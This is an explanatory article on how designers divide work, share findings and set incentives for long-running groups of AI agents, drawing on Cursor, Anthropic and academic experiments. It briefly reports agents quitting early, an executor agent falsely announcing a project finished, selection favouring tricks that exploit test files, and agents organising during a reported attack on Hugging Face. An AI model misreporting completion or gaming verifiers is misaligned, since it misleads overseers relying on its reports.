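# Incentive and Coordination Design for Long-Running Groups of AI Agents

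## Long-running groups of AI agents and what their designer can set

A long-running group of AI agents is a set of language models that work on a shared task, or in a shared workspace, for hours, days or weeks with little human direction. Companies and researchers use such groups to write large programs, look for security flaws and run scientific experiments. The designer, the person or organisation that sets up the group, cannot watch every step and so governs mostly through rules about who does what, what the members share, how the group judges work, what it rewards and what it keeps. Incentive and coordination design is the choice of those rules.

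### Agents, scaffolds and groups

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes each step of this loop. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, plans and acts through a tool. The tool returns a result, and the agent adds the whole exchange to its memory before the next step. For a programming agent, one step might be reading an error message, editing a line and running the test again. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) classifies jobs of 5 to 30 actions as short and jobs of 50 to 500 or more as long.

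The scaffold is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates three parts of the scaffold: a loop that calls the model and carries out its tool requests, a sandbox where code runs, and a permanent log of every event. The scaffold also includes prompts, message channels, scoring programs and schedules, but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A designer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon, whereas the weights usually belong to the company that trained the model.

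Agents form a group when the work of each affects the others. Ten agents editing the same program are a group, unlike ten agents answering unrelated questions. A group with one shared objective is a team. Team members are often copies of a single model, in which case they differ only in their instructions and in what each has read so far.

### What changes when a group runs for days

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job overflows it. The scaffold can make room by compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace older text, or by trimming old tool results. Both methods permanently discard material, and Anthropic notes that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. Anthropic's Managed Agents service therefore keeps the full log outside the window, where the agent can look things up again. A cruder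 option is a reset, which ends the session and starts a new one with an empty context. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

An agent in a long-running group is thus more like a position held by a succession of newcomers than like a single employee. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the clearest case, from early 2026, in which the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Each of the 16 positions averaged about 120 sessions, or eight or nine a day. Every session began in a fresh environment, so the agent had to work out from the shared files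 what the project was and how far it had got.

Information lasts in such a group only if it is written down. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had an agent keep a progress file while it worked for several days on cosmology software. He stresses the entries on failed approaches, since without them later sessions try the same approaches again. Mistakes can also persist, because a wrong note in the file misleads every later session that trusts it. Resets also weaken promises and threats. A session that will end within the hour won't be there for a later reward or penalty, so these have little force unless the scaffold keeps a record and applies the consequences to the next agent in the same role.

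The model can also change, which may make old rules obsolete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets became useless overhead.

### An example: ten agents and one program

Suppose a designer gives ten agents a week to improve a file-compression program. A verifier runs each new version on test files, checks that decompression restores every file exactly, and reports the total compressed size, where smaller is better. *AutoScientists* (2026) formally defines a problem with the same structure, in which several persistent agents start from an initial program, propose new ones and look for the one that does best on a given metric. The designer has to decide five things before the week begins.

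- Division of work: the designer can assign each agent a part of the program, appoint an orchestrator (an agent that hands out the work), or let the agents choose. In Carlini's project an agent claimed a task by writing a small lock file, and the others then had to pick something else.
- Sharing: agents can post every result to a shared log, post only successes, or work apart until the end of the week.
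- Judging: the verifier's score can decide alone, or a judge agent can also read the code and reject versions that nobody could maintain.
- Rewards: extra computing time, or a better score in training, can go to the agent that made an improvement, to all ten equally, or to nobody.
- Retention: the scaffold can keep only the best program, or also the runners-up, the notes, the failed attempts and the prompts that worked.

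These choices interact. If computing time goes to the agent with the best individual score, an agent that posts a good idea in the shared log helps its competitors. The designer wants a program that compresses files in general, but the verifier only measures how well it compresses the test files, so a program tuned to those files would score well and be worthless on others. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other parts of his agents' environment, because agents solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect.

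### Three ways an incentive can act

An incentive is any rule that rewards one behaviour more than another. Money can reward employees because they want it. It is less obvious what could reward a language model.

The designer can state a reward in the prompt, but this seems to do very little as an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first established which outcomes each of seven models consistently preferred, then promised those outcomes in return for winning work. Blind judges favoured the work done for a preferred outcome over the work done for a dispreferred one in 51.2% of decided comparisons, where chance is 50%. When the prompt included a plain exhortation to do well, judges favoured the resulting work over work from the same prompt without it 76.8% of the time. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered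 23 models payment for correct answers on eight tasks and detected no effect, though average accuracy on four of the tasks was already 90% or more, which left little room for improvement.

Prompts still matter as instructions and information. In auction experiments, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that explaining how payoffs depended on a model's choices improved its play more than reframing the same payoffs as gains or losses. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that stated incentives appeared to have no effect unless they were part of the task's actual reward structure. This evidence comes from tasks far shorter than a week of group work, but it gives a designer little reason to rely on promised prizes.

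Selection is the second route, and it works even if the agents don't care about anything. The scaffold keeps some programs, agents or prompts, gives them more computing time and drops the rest. In the compression example, it might copy the prompts and notes of the three best-scoring agents over those of the other seven each night. Whatever those three did becomes more common the next day, including any trick that exploits the test files. *GEPA* (2025) automates this for prompts. It rewrites them using written feedback on trial runs, and preserves variety by keeping the prompts that do best on individual problems as well as the best one overall. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, it beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Selection also happens without anyone planning it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025)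 notes that developers and users discard and replace agents according to how they perform after release, and that habits can also spread culturally. One agent copying a note from another's log would be an example.

The third route is training, which changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores many attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes this as selection inside the model, with training favouring patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. These patterns need not match the designer's purpose. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can come from different motives and lead to very different outcomes once the model is in use. For example, one model may have learned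 to make files small and another to satisfy the verifier, and they will score the same until someone changes the verifier.

A new prompt takes effect at the next call to the model and stops working when the text leaves the context. Selection needs at least one round of scored work and can only choose among things the agents have already produced. Its effects last as long as the scaffold keeps the chosen version. Training is the slowest (the reinforcement-learning runs in the *GEPA* comparison used 24,000 attempts) and by far the most lasting, because the change survives every reset and stays with the model wherever it is used, including in jobs the designer never considered. The three methods are harder to rank by strength. The *GEPA* result shows that selecting prompts can beat changing weights, at least on a small model with a limited budget, but training can instil habits that no prompt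 describes and that persist without reminders. Designers can also combine prompt selection with training, as in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which runs six training steps between rounds of prompt selection.

### Three ideas from economics

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose goals differ from the principal's and whose knowledge or actions the principal cannot fully see. (In economics, the agent need not be a machine.) For example, a homeowner pays a roofer by the day. Only the roofer knows that the job needs three days, and taking five would earn the roofer more. There would be little harm if the roofer wanted only what the owner wanted, or if the owner could see how much work the roof needed.

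With AI agents, the designer is the principal, and the hidden part is the many steps behind a final score, which nobody has time to read. An agent's goals can differ from the designer's without anything like greed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, the budget and the date. An agent that takes it literally pursues a different goal from the buyer's. Mishra-Sharma reports that current models sometimes find an excuse to stop before a long task is complete. His remedy is a loop that sends the agent back to work each time it claims to have finished, up to a set number of rounds.

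In the principal-agent problem, the designer's interests conflict with those of a member of the group. In a social dilemma, the conflict is among the members: each does better by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version here, two of the ten agents, A and B, each choose whether to share or withhold findings, and the scaffold grants each agent extra hours of computing time based on its own score. The first number in each cell is A's hours, and the second is B's.

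| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more hours by withholding, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B shares, and 1 instead of none if B withholds. The same holds for B, so both withhold and get 1 hour each, when sharing would have given them 3 each. An agent that withholds while the other shares is free riding, meaning it uses the other's findings and contributes none of its own.

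An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing alone. In the table, only mutual withholding qualifies, so an equilibrium can be stable and still be bad. A situation can also have several equilibria. If two agents must use the same file format and either of two formats would work, both using the first is an equilibrium, and so is both using the second. The designer only has to name one.

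A designer can also change the payoffs, for example by having the scaffold pool the hours and give each agent half. Each agent then gets 3 hours when both share, 2.5 when only one shares, and 1 when both withhold. Sharing now gives an agent more hours whatever the other does, so mutual sharing is the only equilibrium. Repeating the game can also encourage sharing. If A withholds once and B responds by withholding in every later round, A gains 2 hours once and then loses 2 in each round after that. This deters A only if the scaffold carries the memory of the first round across the resets.

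This reasoning assumes that players respond to payoffs, but the evidence on stated rewards shows that putting a payoff table in a prompt does not guarantee that they will. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) examines this in an environmental policy game, varying whether models are given a role and whether they see the payoffs. Selection and training make the assumption safer because they favour high-payoff behaviour however the model interprets the numbers.

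### From fixed roles to groups that organise themselves

Between 2023 and 2025, designers mostly fixed a group's roles and workflows in advance. In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent split each question among subagents, and the prompts specified how much effort to spend: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic added these rules because early versions had started 50 subagents for simple queries. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) forecast that hard-coded roles would fade as companies trained models to coordinate.

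By 2026 some designers were letting agents divide the work themselves. Carlini used no orchestrator and let each agent pick its next task, though he gave some of them special duties such as removing duplicate code. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt and a shared forum and let them decide the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains its models partly alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. It also reports that in July 2026 hundreds of the company's agents divided themselves into teams, unprompted, during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A designer who no longer assigns roles still decides what the agents can see, what counts as a good result and what the scaffold keeps, and how the agents divide the work depends on those rules.

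## How the work is divided among agents

Dividing a job among agents saves time only if parts of it can be done at the same time. Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, gives the maximum speedup. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, *s* workers finish at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast as one. Five agents can be about 3.6 times as fast as one on a job that is 90% parallel, but only about 1.2 times as fast on a job that is 20% parallel.

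Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents. The researchers assigned each team's 20 programming subtasks in advance so that the agents didn't have to negotiate the division of work. Larger teams gained most when 18 of the subtasks were independent, and almost nothing when 16 depended on one another. Even on the most parallel jobs, teams fell short of the law's limit, and two of the three models accounted for most of the shortfall.

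The law leaves out coordination overhead. Mieczkowski and colleagues use distributed-systems theory to predict that this overhead depends on who assigns the work. If one agent assigns everything, a single slow worker can hold up the team. Agents that pick their own tasks avoid this delay, but they send more messages and overwrite one another's changes. Cursor, which makes programming tools, ran into both problems in its 2026 experiments.

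### Equal agents and a shared file

Cursor wanted a group of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes a first attempt with agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a lock, which prevents other agents from changing the file until the agent holding the lock releases it.

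The agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, failed while holding them, or changed the file without one. Even when the locks worked, most agents spent their time waiting, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Lin reports in a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more prompting did not help.

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, which lets any agent read the file at any time but rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Suppose agents A and B both read that a task is free. A claims it first, so B's claim fails, and B has to read the file again and choose another task. Agents don't wait for a lock, and an agent that crashes doesn't leave the file locked.

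This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the group worked for long periods without making progress. Large changes touch many files, so they are the most likely to conflict with other agents' work. Neither rule gave any agent a reason to take that risk or made any agent responsible for the browser as a whole.

Locks don't have to reduce throughput this much. The agents in Carlini's compiler project locked individual tasks, which left all the others open. Cursor's agents had to wait for access to a single file, which probably explains much of the lost throughput.

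### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next rule gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and each worker focused only on completing one task. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Workers could no longer pass over the hard tasks because planners now chose the tasks. The fresh starts countered drift, in which an agent gradually loses sight of the goal during a long session.

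Hundreds of worker agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code to produce a prototype web browser. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, calls the browser buggy and incomplete and quotes a Cursor engineer who would not switch to it from Chrome.

In Lin's fuller account, Cursor took several attempts to get the roles right. In an early version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and an executor handed out the tasks. The slowest worker held up each cycle, and the plan could not change when workers discovered new problems. Cursor then let the executor do the planning too, so it could hand out new tasks without waiting for everyone to finish. Cursor also dropped the judge after finding that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

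Cursor's executor agent was overloaded because it had to plan, research, assign, review, edit, merge and decide when the work was complete. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and announce that the project was finished when it was not. To limit drift during longer runs, Cursor had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and summarise their work when their context filled up.

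The final design divides planning among many agents. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers never communicate with one another. Each works on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes any concerns and departures from the instructions.

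Cursor also removed an agent called the integrator, which had checked and merged every change, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Similarly, requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors meant that one small mistake stopped the whole group, and many agents rushed to fix it at once. After Cursor relaxed this rule to allow some errors, the error rate stayed low and steady, and the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. However, somebody has to clean up the code before release.

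This engineering history includes no controlled comparison of the designs. Cursor also rewrote its prompts along the way, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the scaffold. The lost throughput is easy to attribute to the locking rule, but it is harder to know how much of the later improvement came from the hierarchy.

### Rules for a crowded codebase

Planners and workers ran into new problems when hundreds of agents were changing the same code. Lin describes Cursor's remedies in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

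Almost every agent added a few lines to some of the same files, and no agent was responsible for keeping those files short. This is a small social dilemma, because adding to a popular file is convenient for each agent but the growing file slows all of them down. Under the new rule, a worker can flag an overgrown file. The system then blocks further changes to it until another agent has split it into smaller files.

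Agents were also too reluctant to change core code that other parts depended on. Cursor now lets an agent make a change that breaks those parts if the change is focused and a comment explains the reason. Everything that relied on the old version then fails to compile. The agents responsible for those parts see the error, read the comment and adapt their code, so the agent that made the change does not have to find and notify them.

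Planners also caused conflicts. Two planners that did not know about each other might build the same component twice, so Cursor told planners to settle design questions themselves and never to delegate one question to two groups. Other planners knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes. They now record their decisions in shared design documents, which the code refers to. When two workers change the same lines, a third agent with no stake in either version merges the changes, because workers tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own.

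Cursor combined several kinds of review. One reviewer might read a worker's full transcript, another might read only the finished code, and another might run on a different model. Reviewers that see different things should miss different errors. Lin suspects that these reviews did much to maintain quality, but does not measure their effect separately.

Cursor compared the old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet and did not know about the test suite used to grade their work. With the model Grok 4.5, the two systems behaved very differently.

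| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 68,000 in about two hours | About one-seventieth of that rate |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |
| Outcome | Cursor paused the run | 80% of tests passed in four hours |

Most of the old system's 68,000 commits came from agents interfering with one another's work. Its 54 packages included three for SQL, the database's query language. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests within four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. The new system also needed much less code. With one combination, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines and the new one used 9,908.

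These are the company's own results. The company changed all the rules at once, along with the software that stores and merges the code, so the comparison cannot show which rule mattered most. It also cannot show that a hierarchy beats a flat group, because both systems had planners and workers.

It does show that separate roles can also save money, because a designer can give the workers a cheaper model. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens (the units of text that models read and write, which providers charge for). The workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles, but $411 when Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work.

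### Three prompts and five models

Anthropic tried to change how agents divided their work by changing only the prompt. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each run lasted 12 hours. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository.

One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The last made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds unsuited to people.

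The models differed much more. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the group had merged by the end of the run. It also measured code sharing, the extent to which an agent worked on files that others had written. An agent's score is the average fraction of code in its files that came from other agents, with more weight given to files where the agent wrote a larger fraction itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, while an agent that worked only on files it had written entirely itself would score zero.

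| Model | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and far fewer in larger groups | Agents changed the same files but often abandoned conflicting changes |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, with each agent keeping to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by working on separate code. A high merge rate is therefore poor evidence of teamwork unless the agents also share code. Only the Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while sharing code, and they did not produce a good game either.

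The failure of the chief-executive prompt is weaker evidence against hierarchy than it seems. The prompt told agents to obey a manager but left them with the same forum and repository as the others. Cursor's scaffold enforced its hierarchy by giving workers only their own task and letting them report only to the planner that had set it. The games were also so poor that a better division of work might not have visibly improved them.

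### When a manager helps and when it hurts

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared flat and orchestrated teams. The agents, all copies of the small model Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours on problems where a verifier scored every attempt and only the best one counted. In a flat team, ten agents had no roles or assigned work and posted their findings on a shared forum. In an orchestrated team, one agent assigned the work and collected the reports, and the workers did not communicate with one another.

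In the published comparison, orchestrated teams scored lower than flat teams on all three tasks: a groundwater problem, a machine-learning problem and a piece of code for graphics chips. They also scored lower than the same number of agents working alone. On the groundwater problem, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. The researchers think orchestrated teams did worse because workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn about one another's findings only through it.

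However, the experiment added a manager and removed the forum at the same time. A team with both might have done as well as the flat team, or better.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that central coordination did better in some experiments. They tested nine models in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Every structure had the same total computing budget, so each member of a larger team had less. In some teams, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the results. In others, peers debated in rounds, or agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. The table shows the change in average score compared with a single agent.

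| Task | Orchestrator | Debating peers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. But peers that debated gained almost as much as teams with a manager, and even agents that never communicated gained 57%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from having several agents work on the question, and only a small part from the manager.

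An orchestrator can still help by checking and combining the work. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, single agents left out information they had already established, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated teams.

The Minecraft tasks are too simple to be worth dividing among agents. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. An orchestrated team might assign one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent can already see, and a third to do the crafting. The team then uses much of its budget on messages between agents.

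Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports an extreme case from a less formal trial in the same game, in which researchers gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilisation. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The trial had no smaller group for comparison, so it cannot show how much such behaviour held the colony back.

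Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with one of two programming benchmarks, but the statistical relationship behind the exact threshold weakened under their stricter checks.

Their findings may not carry over to groups that run for days. Trials averaged only 4,800 tokens, compared with trillions for Cursor's projects, and no team had more than nine agents. When the token budget is that small, each message noticeably reduces what an agent has left for its own work.

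### Why the findings seem to conflict

Cursor's agents needed planners, but Wang and colleagues' teams did better without a manager. The type of work may explain the difference. Cursor's agents were building a browser, whose parts have to fit together, so someone had to decide where one part ended and the next began. Wang and colleagues' teams were searching for one high-scoring solution, which doesn't need such boundaries. In that kind of search, each agent can try what it likes and benefits from hearing quickly what worked for the others, so passing every finding through one agent only slows the work.

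Other experiments confirm that interdependent code is hard to write in parallel. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), each agent had its own requirement to implement in the same code. With openly available models, a single agent doing all the work succeeded in 96% of cases, while parallel agents succeeded in only 32%, even though agents in both setups could check their code against the correct tests. Having the agents take turns restored performance but is impractical with hundreds of agents. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build, which Cursor's planners decide for their agents.

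Interdependent tasks do not always need a manager, though. Each step of a Minecraft recipe needs the result of the one before it, so a single agent should do them all, and adding an orchestrator halved the score. A planner is more useful for a task like building a browser, where the parts depend on one another's design but agents can build them at the same time once that design is settled.

Carlini's compiler is a harder case, because its parts had to fit together and it had no orchestrator. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) identifies the model as Opus 4.6, the same model that merged few of its changes in Anthropic's game experiment. The compiler group was small, and its tests showed every agent what the code had to do. Good tests can replace some of a manager's decisions, but the work still had to be divided. According to *Avalon-M1*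 (2026), the agents stopped gaining from parallel work when they all ran into the same large bug.

The type of work is therefore only part of the explanation. Another part is whether the manager has to pass information between workers as well as assign their tasks. Cursor's planners assign tasks, but finished work goes straight into the shared code, where every later worker can find it. Wang and colleagues' orchestrator had to assign the tasks and pass on all the findings. Cursor hit the same bottleneck when it made all work pass through one integrator, even though its agents were writing interdependent code rather than searching for a single score.

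*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) supports this account. Its agents found one another's messages by searching a shared store, and they outperformed a system built around a coordinator with the same amount of compute. On this evidence, a designer who needs a planner should let it divide the work but give the workers another way to see each other's results.

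Neither Cursor nor Wang and colleagues compared a planner with and without such a channel, so this remains an inference. The closest test is a hybrid structure in Kim and colleagues' experiments, which combined an orchestrator with limited messages between peers. Its average success rate was slightly lower than that of the orchestrator alone (45.2% against 46.3%), and it needed far more exchanges. The difference in success is small and the budgets were tiny, but the result shows that an extra channel can add overhead.

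In the compression example, the ten agents could begin as a flat group that tests rival ideas and posts the scores. If the best idea required rewriting the program in several connected parts, one agent could decide on the design and assign the parts, while the shared log stayed open to everyone.

Delegation can lead to errors even when the division is sensible, because the new agent lacks the background of the agent that assigned the task. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, examined six group structures, some with managers and some without. Newly delegated agents made errors with their tools up to 2.3 times as often in their first two steps as later on. Agents in these groups also went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something the group had already tried. A judge model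 rated whether agents were off track, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain. The paper's remedy is to let an agent split its own task when it discovers a need to, and to give every new agent the original instruction as well as its own assignment.

Better models may make some of these rules unnecessary. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested delegation and parallel peers on machine-learning projects, and concluded that orchestration matters less for strong recent models. The best attempt from three parallel runs was better than the best from one, but the agents were poor at recognising it, so the work they submitted was about as good as with a single run. Tested rules can also fail with a new model. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite comparison, but under the existing prompts the model fell into runaway spirals that the other models had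 not shown, so the company used GPT-5.5 instead.

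## How agents share findings, and how large a group should be

Agents that share their findings have to outperform best-of-*N*, a simpler arrangement in which the designer runs the same number of agents (*N*) separately and keeps the highest-scoring result. Best-of-*N* needs a verifier to pick that result, but no messages or manager. An extra attempt can raise the best score but never lower it, so ten agents usually beat one even if they never communicate. A fair test of sharing therefore compares a group with an equal number of independent agents given the same task and resources.

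A comparison by Anthropic did not meet this standard, so its headline numbers are misleading. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned its own section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21.

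The group used 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to focus on each project's core code. About half of the group's findings were outside that code. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The group did benefit from choosing where to look, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, but Anthropic did not test that. The two sets of findings had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, and the group missed nine that the independent agents found.

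### A protocol for sharing findings

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, made a more controlled comparison. They gave small groups and equal numbers of independent agents the same model, task and tools, and the same resources for each agent. The groups were flat. Their members worked in a shared folder and all received the same prompt, which set out these steps:

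1. Claim a slot. Each agent tries to create a numbered folder. The file system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents can hold the same slot.
2. Declare a distinct approach. The agent writes down what it plans to try and reads the other agents' plans. If an agent with a lower number has already chosen the same approach, it has to pick another.
3. Post findings with evidence. The agent records the score of every attempt in a common log. It posts notable findings with measurements, so that others can reproduce them, and lists failed ideas in a separate file.
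4. Adopt a peer's approach only when its measured score is clearly better. The prompt makes exceptions for an agent whose own approach is blocked and for the end of the run.
5. Keep one variation. An agent that adopts a peer's approach preserves at least one real difference, such as a parameter or a special case.

An agent whose score has not improved in three attempts must also switch to a fundamentally different approach that no active peer is using. The software enforces only the first step, and the rest depends on the agents following the prompt.

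Wang and colleagues suggested ways for their flat teams to use the forum, but set no rule about trying different things. On the groundwater problem, agents in 86% of the teams began announcing experiments in advance so that teammates wouldn't repeat them. These announcements were unreliable. In two runs that the researchers checked against the verifier's records, 43% of the announcements were for an untried setting that the agent then tested within two minutes, while a third were for a setting that a teammate had already tested. Agents also copied each other's solutions quickly. In one team of nine, after an agent posted a new best solution on the forum, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score.

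### What communicating agents achieved

Park and colleagues first tested their protocol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls. Each game has six to ten levels and limits the number of moves on each level. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, with 64 single-agent trials per game and 20 trials for each group size. Sonnet 4.6 usually fails these games, which leaves more room to see whether communication helps than with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve these games easily. The table shows the average share of trials in which at least one agent finished the game.

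| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating agents | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the group | 13 | 33 |

The whole gain comes from four games, since groups of five never finished the other 21. None of the 64 single agents finished LP85, one of the four, but groups of five finished it in 65% of trials. On FT09, another of the four, groups of three succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 26% for the best of three independent agents.

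These effects are large, but the figure of 33 is uncertain. The published rates imply that single agents finished each of the other two games once in 64 trials. One more success in either game would have lowered the estimate from 33 to about 26, and one fewer would have raised it to 64.

Communicating agents produced nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching the success rate of five communicating agents would have taken 33 independent agents, which would have used 4.9 times as many tokens as the group of five. On LP85 and a second game, a single agent allowed five times the usual number of moves did much worse than five communicating agents allowed the usual number each.

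Weaker members improved too. ARC-AGI-3's official score compares an agent's moves with those of human players. The average member of a group of five scored 8.9%, against 3.8% for the average independent agent and 8.8% for the best of five independent agents. Some of this improvement may come from a scaffold rule that made leading agents pause until their slowest active teammate caught up, so slower agents could read about a discovery before they had used up their own moves.

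The second task was a packing puzzle. Agents wrote a program to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and the score was the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. In three hours, the best of 20 groups of three scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894.

The logs of that winning run show how an idea improved as it passed between agents. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score hardly moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to search much more thoroughly, which took the score past 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box.

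Groups of four also beat single agents when both had up to 72 hours, by 0.922 to 0.893 with one model and 0.910 to 0.891 with another. The longer runs scored below the three-hour record, which the researchers attribute to having only two groups per model instead of 20. All these figures are the best of several runs, so they depend partly on the number of runs.

The last task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that communicated for 96 hours got the program down to 1,957 bytes. The smallest program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

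The four agents began with different designs. When one found a compact network, the other three adopted it within ten minutes and improved different parts of it. Late in the run, one agent's version was 23 bytes larger than the group's best. That agent combined its version with a teammate's smaller final layer, and the result took the lead. Best-of-*N* would have discarded the larger version and the useful idea in it.

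### Why sharing can beat independent attempts

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model of a job that needs several improvements in sequence. Suppose two agents work on the file-compression program, which needs three improvements, each building on the last. The table gives the hours each agent would take to find them.

| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
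| Agent B alone | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| A and B sharing each improvement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

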